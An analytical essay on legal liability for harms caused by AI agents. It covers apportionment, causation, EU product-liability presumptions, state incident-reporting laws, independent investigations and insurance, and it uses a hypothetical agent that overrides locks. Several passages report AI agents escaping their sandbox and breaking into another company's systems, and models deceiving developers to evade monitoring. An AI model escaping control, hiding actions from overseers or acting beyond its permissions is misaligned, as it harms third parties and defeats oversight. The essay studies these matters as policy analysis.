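Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers while they regard AI as socially useful, which is consistent with past cases. Judges refused to extend strict liability to boilers and tank cars, which industry needed, and have usually preferred negligence where care can do much to prevent harm. Calo also told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

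Courts are also unlikely to choose a single rule for all AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue for different rules for different kinds of harm, though they ask whether tort law can manage such variety in what looks like one subject. If a court accepts strict liability, it will probably be for an agent that causes physical damage after escaping from a well-run test, because that case would meet most of the traditional conditions.

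A legislature could name the activity in advance and include the cost of repairing computer systems, which the common law leaves out. Porcaro thinks this would suit state legislatures because they could act without first working out what careful AI development requires. They would still have to decide which tests are dangerous enough for strict liability, and the companies that run the most tests would know far more about that than the legislators.

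## How is the loss divided when several parties contributed?

A court may find the developer, the software firm and the property company all liable for the same ruined vaccines. It then has to decide how much each of them pays, and who bears the shortfall if one of them can't pay.

### Contributions that do harm only together

Suppose the original model never gets past a lock, and the repair tickets do nothing by themselves because they are only text. The model gets past locks once the software firm has trained it on the tickets. Both the model and the tickets are causes under the "but for" test, which can't rank them. Neither produces any of the capability alone, so the capability can't be divided into a share from each.

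Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, call equal division the natural answer in such cases, but accept that a court may charge a careless party more. American juries usually assign percentages. Under the third *Restatement*, they consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew about the risk, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. When every contribution was necessary, the strength of the connection does little to distinguish the parties, so the percentages mostly reflect fault. A jury might assign 50% to the software firm for never reading its tickets, 40% to the developer for not warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals, and 10% to the property company for giving the agent control of every switch.

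### When one company can't pay

Suppose the ground floor housed a regional vaccine store, the loss was $10 million, and the software firm is bankrupt with nothing left for its creditors. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim collects $4 million from the developer and $1 million from the property company but does not recover the other $5 million.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from either solvent company. The company that pays can then bring a contribution claim against the others for whatever it paid beyond its own share. But a contribution claim against a bankrupt firm is worthless, so unless the law reallocates the missing $5 million, whichever solvent company the victim chose to pursue bears it. Some courts, including California's, divide it in proportion to the solvent companies' shares. Those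 shares are four to one here, so the developer bears $4 million of the missing amount and the property company $1 million.

| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Property company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the developer | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the property company | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
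| Joint and several, with reallocation | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |

The third row is the hardest to defend, because the property company bears 60% of the loss for 10% of the fault. Results like this have led many American states to limit joint and several liability. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is over 50%, so the victim in this example would receive $5 million. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, such as spoiled vaccines, but not for pain and suffering.

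The usual defence of joint and several liability is that the parties at fault, rather than an innocent victim, should carry the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. This is convincing for the property company, which chose the software firm and could have asked whether it was insured, but less so for the developer of an open-weight model, which may not know who has modified it. Still, the victim had even less control over what happened than the developer did, and reallocation at least prevents the worst results.

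### When nobody can tell which model was running

The property company might have used two tuned models from different firms, sent each task to whichever was cheaper, and kept no logs. The clinic would then know that one of the models turned off its circuit but couldn't prove which, so its claims against both firms would fail under the ordinary rules.

The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the other had caused it, because otherwise two careless people might both escape liability. This rule, known as alternative liability, would help the clinic if both firms had carelessly sold models that get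 past locks, but not if only one of the models had the fault and nobody knew which, since the other firm would have done nothing wrong.

The rule also works badly when there are many possible culprits. In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage, had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made the pills. Under later California law, these companies owe only their own shares, so a victim who sues the makers of 90% of the drug recovers at most 90% of her loss.

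Market-share liability made sense for DES because every company used the same formula, but tuned models differ. Suppose model A handled 70% of the property company's tasks and gets past a lock in 1 task out of 10,000, while model B handled 30% and does so in 5 out of 10,000. Under a market-share rule, model A's maker would pay 70% of the loss, although the chance that model A was responsible is only 32% (0.7 × 1, divided by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5).

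A court could instead make each firm liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, so A's maker would pay 32% of the loss and B's would pay 68%. The House of Lords adopted a similar rule in *Barker v Corus* (2006) for employers who had exposed the same worker to asbestos, although Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer in that case.

The dissenting judges in *Sindell* objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. That is unfair in a single case, but the errors tend to cancel out over many cases. Out of 100 accidents like the clinic's, model B would cause about 68, and its maker would pay 68% of the total. Under the ordinary "more likely than not" rule, B's maker would pay for all 100 and A's maker for none.

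In a preface to a 2022 reprint of Ferey and Dehez, the economist Bruno Deffains makes a different objection, that a defendant's share depends on how many other possible culprits there are rather than on its own activity, so dividing the loss this way does little to prevent harm. This objection is much weaker if the shares reflect both how much people use each model and how often it fails.

Exact copies of one open-weight model, run by several hosting companies, would be much more like DES. But the victim would then know which developer made the model and could sue it. Market shares would matter mainly if the developer were exempt from liability or bankrupt.

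Good logs would avoid this problem, but a developer that publishes its model's weights may benefit from not having them. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove that the attacker used a particular open-weight model, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can log each use. The need to prove causation therefore gives an advantage to developers that choose the riskier form of release. In a negligence case, such a developer must at least consider that a jury may hold the decision to publish the weights against it.

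### The Shapley value

Economists have a formal way to divide a joint result, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Ferey and Dehez apply it to damages. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Charge each contributor with the damage that its arrival adds, then take the average over all the orders. If *v*(*S*) is the damage that a group *S* would have caused without the others, and *n* is the number of contributors, then contributor *i* pays

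Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that includes *i*, and *s* is the size of the group.

With two necessary contributors, the developer and the modifier, there are two possible orders of arrival. In each, the first to arrive adds nothing to the loss and the second adds the full $10 million. Each party comes first in one order and second in the other, so each pays the average of zero and $10 million, which is $5 million. With three necessary contributors there are six orders, and each party comes last in two of them, so each pays a third of the loss, or about $3.33 million.

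The formula also works when either of two causes would have been enough alone, where the "but for" test fails. If two agents both sent the command to turn off the circuit, the harm would have happened even if only one had sent it. Whichever agent is counted first adds all the damage, so the split is again equal. Ferey and Dehez examine such cases in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

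The main argument for the formula is that no other rule meets three plausible conditions: the shares add up to the whole loss, parties who add equal damage pay equal amounts, and a party's share depends only on the damage it adds. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, recommend it on similar grounds for companies that fixed prices together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses it to divide blame within a group.

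But the formula leaves out fault and control. The software firm that never read its tickets pays the same as the property company that made one small mistake with its permissions. The result also depends on how a court counts the parties. If the software firm had bought its tickets from a separate data company, there would be four necessary contributors, and the developer's share would fall from a third to a quarter, even though the accident was the same.

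Courts can account for fault by giving the parties different weights. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) calls a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it. This means each group pays at least the damage it would have caused alone, and no more than it added to the damage the others would have caused. If every party's contribution was necessary for the harm, these limits are zero and the whole loss, so any division is acceptable. The theory therefore helps a court most when part of the harm is separable.

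In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, an employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore the cost of the fall and 25% of the cost of the amputation, £81,947 in all, and the hospital trust bore the remaining £84,006. The third *Restatement* likewise recommends first separating the damage by cause, then dividing each part by responsibility.

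Ferey and Dehez conclude that courts already follow the logic of a weighted Shapley value. But a suitable choice of weights can reproduce any acceptable judgment, so the match is weak evidence of how judges think.

The same method can be applied to a tuned model. Suppose the original model would have cut the power for an hour and spoiled $2 million of vaccines, while the tuned model kept it off all night and spoiled $10 million. With equal weights, the developer pays the first $2 million and half of the other $8 million, or $6 million in total. Awkwardly, the developer always pays at least half in a two-party case, because tickets can't do any harm without a model. It would be fairer to ask how a typical rival model would have behaved after tuning on the same tickets. If most rivals would have become just as dangerous, the developer's choices made little difference.

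It is also unclear how well such a division encourages care. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that it gives injurers the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. Ferey and Dehez are more cautious, noting that the best incentives sometimes require injurers to pay more in total than the victim lost. Their caution seems justified where liability does not depend on fault. If three companies each expect to pay a third of a certain $10 million loss, none will spend $4 million of its own money to prevent it.

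Ten contributors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) gives a fast way to compute similar weights for losses that spread through a network, which might eventually suit long chains of agents. With three companies and one office block, the calculation is easy, but the facts it depends on are hard to establish.

### Comparing the original model with the tuned one

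To separate the contributions, a court needs to know what effect each would have had without the others. Repeating the night's request on an unmodified copy of the model can show part of this. Hacker and Holweg would prepare for the comparison by dividing the testing in advance. The developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where customers will use it. They accept that the developer can be liable in a few cases even if the original model behaves well, such as when the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations.

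If the original model behaves well in 1,000 runs, an expert can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. Fine-tuning may only have made an existing fault more common.

The expert must also reconstruct the night accurately, which requires the exact version of the model, its settings and standing instructions, and the messages that the switches sent back. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may have replaced that version long before the trial. An open-weight model is easier to preserve because anyone can keep a copy.

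### Evidence and presumptions under the PLD

A tenant who lost insulin in the power cut can't run such experiments, but under the PLD, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This may include new documents that the defendant has to compile from what it knows, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

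The European Parliament and Council set no rules for disclosure by companies that are not being sued. A tenant who sues only the software firm may therefore have to rely on national law to get the developer's test results, which is a good reason to sue both companies.

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but several presumptions help:

| What the tenant establishes | What the court presumes |
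|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of them the tenant could not prove |

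The last presumption fits AI best. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the tenant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. The presumption will help more in some countries than in others. "Likely" is a much lower standard than the near-certainty that some European courts require, but it may change little where claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

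These presumptions can establish that the tuned model was defective without showing whose work caused the defect. That matters little to the tenant, because companies liable for the same damage under the PLD are jointly and severally liable. A company can't reduce what it owes the tenant by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed. It may owe less if the tenant was also at fault, for example by carelessly ignoring a safety update.

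The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others, but national law decides how they share the loss. Deffains describes the French approach as dividing the loss according to how serious each party's fault was and its causal role. If nobody was at fault, only the causal role counts, or failing that, the parties pay equally. Liability under the PLD doesn't require fault, so judges who take this approach may often have only causation to consider. If every contribution was necessary, they would probably divide the loss equally, as in the Shapley calculation.

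### Causal uncertainty in negligence cases

American claimants have no comparable list of presumptions for AI. Some scholars argue that models are too opaque for negligence law, because nobody can trace an error through billions of weights. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already look at policies, decisions and accident rates rather than tracing a careless driver's error through the brain, and can do the same for AI companies.

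He takes more seriously the problem of proving that the careless part of a company's conduct caused the harm. The clinic would lose on this point if proper tests had only a 39% chance of revealing the model's skill with locks. Weil sees this problem as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims.

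In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Courts can be especially willing to draw this inference when the carelessness is serious. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not try to rescue a missing sailor whom the crew had last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though the sailor might already have been dead.

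The *Zuchowicz* approach could rescue the clinic's claim, since the main reason for testing a model on locked equipment is to find out whether it gets past locks. But it would be all or nothing:

| Approach to a 39% chance | What the software firm pays on a $10 million loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Nothing |
| *Zuchowicz* | $10 million |
| Liability in proportion to probability | $3.9 million |

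The last figure best matches the harm that the firm's carelessness would cause over many accidents. American courts have mostly limited that approach to patients who lost a chance of recovery through medical negligence, so the clinic would probably have to argue for one of the extremes. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would remove the difficulty. He suspects that the defendant's apparent carelessness would still influence judges who were unsure about causation.

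### How contracts move the loss

Companies often agree in advance who will bear such losses. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's liability, and many contracts also cap what a supplier owes. Suppose all three companies are solvent this time, but the software firm's contract with the property company caps its liability at $200,000. The property company pays the victim the full $10 million and recovers $4 million from the developer. If the cap applies to contribution claims, the property company recovers only $200,000 from the software firm and bears $5.8 million itself, although it was 10% responsible.

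Such terms, like the disclaimers in open licences, don't bind the victim, who can still recover the whole loss. The PLD also forbids national laws that cap what an injured person may claim. An indemnity only helps if the company that gave it can pay, so one from the bankrupt software firm would have been useless.

Contracts could place the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, but the company with more bargaining power usually writes the terms, and a small firm may accept a risk it can neither control nor pay for. Microsoft and OpenAI both announced in 2023 that they would defend certain customers against copyright claims, but those promises don't cover losses such as a clinic's vaccines. American courts tend to require very clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own negligence.

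The European Parliament and Council allow a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek recourse from that company if the software turns out to be defective. Small companies are broadly those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The rule is meant to support innovation, and the manufacturer is liable to the victim anyway. If the software firm qualified and had such an agreement with the property company, it could avoid repaying the property company for a defect that the firm was much better placed to find. The original developer would not have signed that agreement, so if it paid the tenant first, it could presumably still claim against the firm.

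## What can institutions do where lawsuits fall short?

The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to look for dangers in its products, but also a reason not to, because whatever it finds can help the people who sue it. Ramakrishnan explains that a developer's test results can help prove that its model caused an injury. They can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason not to look. Ramakrishnan finds this more worrying in AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and no regulator yet requires them to look for dangers, as regulators require of car and chemical makers.

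The same pressure affects what companies say in public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candour, since the firms that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They also report the opposite view, that frequent warnings help a developer show it took the danger seriously. That argument will probably work only for a developer that acted on its warnings.

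### Making ignorance expensive

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 20% chance of an accident that costs other people $10 million. A reliable test costs $10,000, and removing the ability costs $1.5 million. If the developer skips the test, the victims have only a 50% chance of winning in court, because they lack the evidence the test would have produced.

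Testing and fixing costs the developer $160,000 on average, while skipping the test costs it only $100,000. The developer therefore won't run the test, even though it is worth running because skipping it leads to $200,000 in expected harm to others.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change this calculation by adding extra damages if a developer injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Doubling the damages would be enough here:

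| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Double damages for a developer that did not look | $200,000 | $160,000 |

The weak point is deciding who "did not look". If a developer ran a thousand tests but missed the one that mattered, a court would have to decide whether its search was reasonable, the same question courts face in negligence cases. Some of Ramakrishnan's other proposals are easier to apply. He would consider extra damages for developers that hired no competent independent investigators or left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer was using. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had hired no outside investigators could be personally liable.

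Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would still have to prove causation, and a developer that never tests produces less evidence of it. Proof that the developer knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. A developer that already faces ruinous damages has little to lose, and might race ahead hoping to earn enough to survive. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

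### Protecting those who report

Another way to counter the disincentive is to stop people from using a disclosure against whoever made it. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports an inadvertent, non-criminal mistake within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty. A 2005 federal law gives hospitals a similar protection by making their analyses of errors privileged if they prepare them for a registered safety organisation. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, so an injured patient can still use them to prove what happened.

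The hospital rule would adapt well to AI. The clinic could still obtain the agent's logs and a copy of the model, but the software firm's own study of what went wrong would stay out of court. The clinic would lose what might be its best evidence, which is justified only if the study reaches somebody who can act on it.

California has so far protected employees more than companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing staff who assess safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protection also covers reports that a company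 has broken the act's other requirements. One of those is that a company follow its own published safety plan, so an employee can report a failure to follow the plan without having to prove that the failure was dangerous.

The act exempts the company's incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't bar their use as evidence in a lawsuit.

### Reporting incidents

In an earlier version of the example, the software firm's model runs in 500 buildings, and in each it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of cutting off something important. The firm would see about one accident every two years and could dismiss it as a fluke. If 200 firms sell similar agents, an office that collects all their reports would see about 100 accidents a year, and might notice that many of them involve locks, even if nobody had predicted the ability that caused them.

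SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an incident must be one of four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
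- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The word "foreseeable" may exclude some harms from unplanned capabilities. If a model hurt no one but destroyed $2 billion of property through an ability nobody could have foreseen, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

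New York and Illinois have copied these definitions but require companies to report incidents sooner. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's deadline also starts when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* dates the final version of that law, the RAISE Act, to March 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three states.

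| Law | In force | Deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

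California's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer of an equally capable model must report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. Only the state's attorney general can enforce New York's law. Victims can't enforce it themselves, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. The definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars and no requirement that the harm was foreseeable. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other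 serious harm. The AI Act also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for providers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules for those systems.

Probably none of these laws would have required anyone to report the clinic's accident. Training the original model took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which is about 3% of the American threshold and less than a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

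#### Why California did not require a report in July

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much harder to justify excluding from mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the three states' shared definition of an incident to the escape. Three of the four kinds of incident require physical harm, which the escape did not cause, and the fourth involves deception. The agents did get around their restrictions, but it was unclear at the time whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI, and it was even harder to show that the escape materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reaches the same conclusion more firmly.

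California's officials agreed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, as well as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would cover a repeat of what happened in July but would miss a different kind of surprise.

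Arnold and Llerena have a better test. They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields like biology and hacking, and security failures. Under this test, the fact that nobody expected an ability is a reason to report it. The duty would be broad, so they would keep the reports short and let agencies ask for more when something looks serious.

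They also warn against making a report depend on a risk assessment without setting minimum requirements for the assessment, because a company can then avoid the report by assessing less. SB 53 has a version of this problem. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must follow their published plans for these assessments, but they write the plans themselves.

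### Investigating what happened

A report that a model did something strange doesn't explain why it happened. Aviation has a separate institution for finding causes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but can't fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers contribute staff who know the aircraft, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. Courts can't admit the Board's report as evidence in a damages case, although claimants can use the facts its investigators collected.

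This approach suits harms that nobody intended, because an investigator doesn't need a defendant. In the clinic's case, one team could study the tickets, the model, the agent's permissions and the switches, and conclude that all of them were necessary for the accident. Thompson criticised the 9/11 Commission for declining to assign individual blame, but air-accident investigators can leave blame aside because courts deal with it separately.

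#### The inquiry of August 2026

The closest AI equivalent so far is the study of the July incident by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the study's terms in unusual detail.

| | Air-accident investigation | The August 2026 inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Board | OpenAI, by invitation |
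| Who sets its limits | The Board | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July |
| Access | The Board can demand evidence | What OpenAI agreed to share, with six days on its premises |
| Funding | Public money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Control over the text | The Board | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Almost all the agent records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. A court would care most about that question, because OpenAI's staff had traced strange activity to the agents' message board on 27 June. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report did a good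 job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

Within its limits, the inquiry seems to have been fairly independent. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It also agreed to a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report in advance and did not vouch for it.

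They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Personal integrity can't remove this problem, because investigators who need an invitation have to think about the next one. Air-accident boards don't face it because they can investigate without being invited.

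METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, in-depth investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining is the most useful step for assigning responsibility, because it could show which contribution produced an ability.

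A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers by May 2026. An investigating body would have to choose among cases, and it would almost certainly pass over one involving a clinic's refrigerators. An AI board also couldn't count on having records the way air-accident investigators can, because airliners have to carry flight recorders and most AI agents have no comparable legal requirement. The property company, for example, might have kept no logs.

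### Insurance

The clinic may not need to sue if its own insurance covers spoiled stock. The insurer would pay regardless of who was at fault, and could then sue the companies itself, with more money and better experts than the clinic has. For small accidents, this is probably the quickest way to compensate someone harmed by an AI ability nobody intended.

The companies' own liability insurance is less dependable. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The clauses define generative AI as a trained system that can produce content or responses, including text and code, and an insurer would surely argue that this includes an agent's commands to a switch. The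 insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. But some specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures.

In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). This makes the risk hard for insurers to price, because nobody knows who will have to pay for the harm.

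Accidents may also happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 office blocks, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $5 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If every block runs the same model, and a hidden ability causes the loss in all of them in one year out of 100, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes $500 million in the bad year.

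Insurers could in principle require safety precautions as a condition of cover, as they do with sprinklers, but they would need to know which precautions work. Ramakrishnan cites an article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that uses the history of cybersecurity to describe the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance.

### What nuclear power and vaccines suggest

#### The Price-Anderson Act

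Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers were unwilling to cover the worst possible nuclear accidents. The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every US operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses. In 2024, it extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

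The fund pays whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault. After an extraordinary accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

Much of this would help with unplanned capabilities. Victims could claim compensation without working out whether the developer or the modifier had produced the capability. Developers would pay most of the money only after an accident, so little would sit idle. They would also have a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' disasters.

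But regulators license every reactor and know where it is. Most AI models have no such license, and a victim may be unable to tell which open-weight model an attacker used, let alone who modified it. A fund limited to large developers could avoid having to identify the model only by making those developers pay for harm from everyone's models. There are also far fewer large developers than reactors. If five of them pledged $10 billion each, the fund would have $50 billion, which is enough for a serious accident but far too little for one that kills a million people.

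The liability cap is the most questionable part of the nuclear scheme to copy for AI. It makes the industry insurable by leaving the public to bear the largest losses, which AI developers already have too little reason to prevent. In nuclear power, strict licensing partly makes up for this. The scheme has also never faced a true catastrophe. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

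#### Vaccine compensation

Since 1988, Americans injured by common childhood vaccines have had to bring their claims to a federal programme before suing the manufacturer. If an injury is on the programme's table and appears within the period listed there, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the awards, which have passed $5 billion. An injured person can reject the result and go to court, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that a manufacturer is not liable for a vaccine's design.

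The tax addresses Ramakrishnan's complaint that liability makes a company pay for all the harm from a product whose benefits mostly go to others. It would also be cheap for everyday agents. The expected loss across the software firm's 500 buildings was $25,000 a year, so a levy of $50 a year per building would cover it, not counting the cost of running the fund.

The table is harder to copy, because doctors can list a vaccine's side effects only after studying many similar injuries. An unplanned capability may cause harm that nobody has listed. A fund for AI would need a looser rule, perhaps one that covers any physical damage an agent does outside its instructions, and would then have to examine each claim. A flat levy also charges careful and careless firms the same amount. The fund could correct this by suing to recover its payments from firms that had skipped obvious tests, and it would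 have far more resources for a lawsuit than the clinic.

### New liability or new protection?

Some legislators want to strengthen lawsuits. On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The same day, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate METR's evidence on incidents with agents and how to anticipate them. The AI LEAD Act, already proposed, would create some of the civil liability, but Congress does not appear to have passed any such law by early December.

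Civil liability of this kind could cover losses that would otherwise go uncompensated, such as Hugging Face's financial losses. Criminal liability is much riskier, because an engineer who fears prosecution has an even stronger reason not to record test results.

Other legislators have proposed shielding developers from some liability in return for disclosure. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect the developer of an advanced model from liability for catastrophic harm if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In the US Senate, Cynthia Lummis's narrower RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers publish how their models work and update that documentation with newly discovered failures.

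Such shields are meant to reward openness and let companies plan ahead, but publishing a plan takes little effort, and a plan can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was merely careless about an unplanned capability would owe nothing for a catastrophe, even if a test would easily have revealed the capability. The RISE Act comes closer to what victims and other companies need, because it protects only developers that report new failures as they appear.

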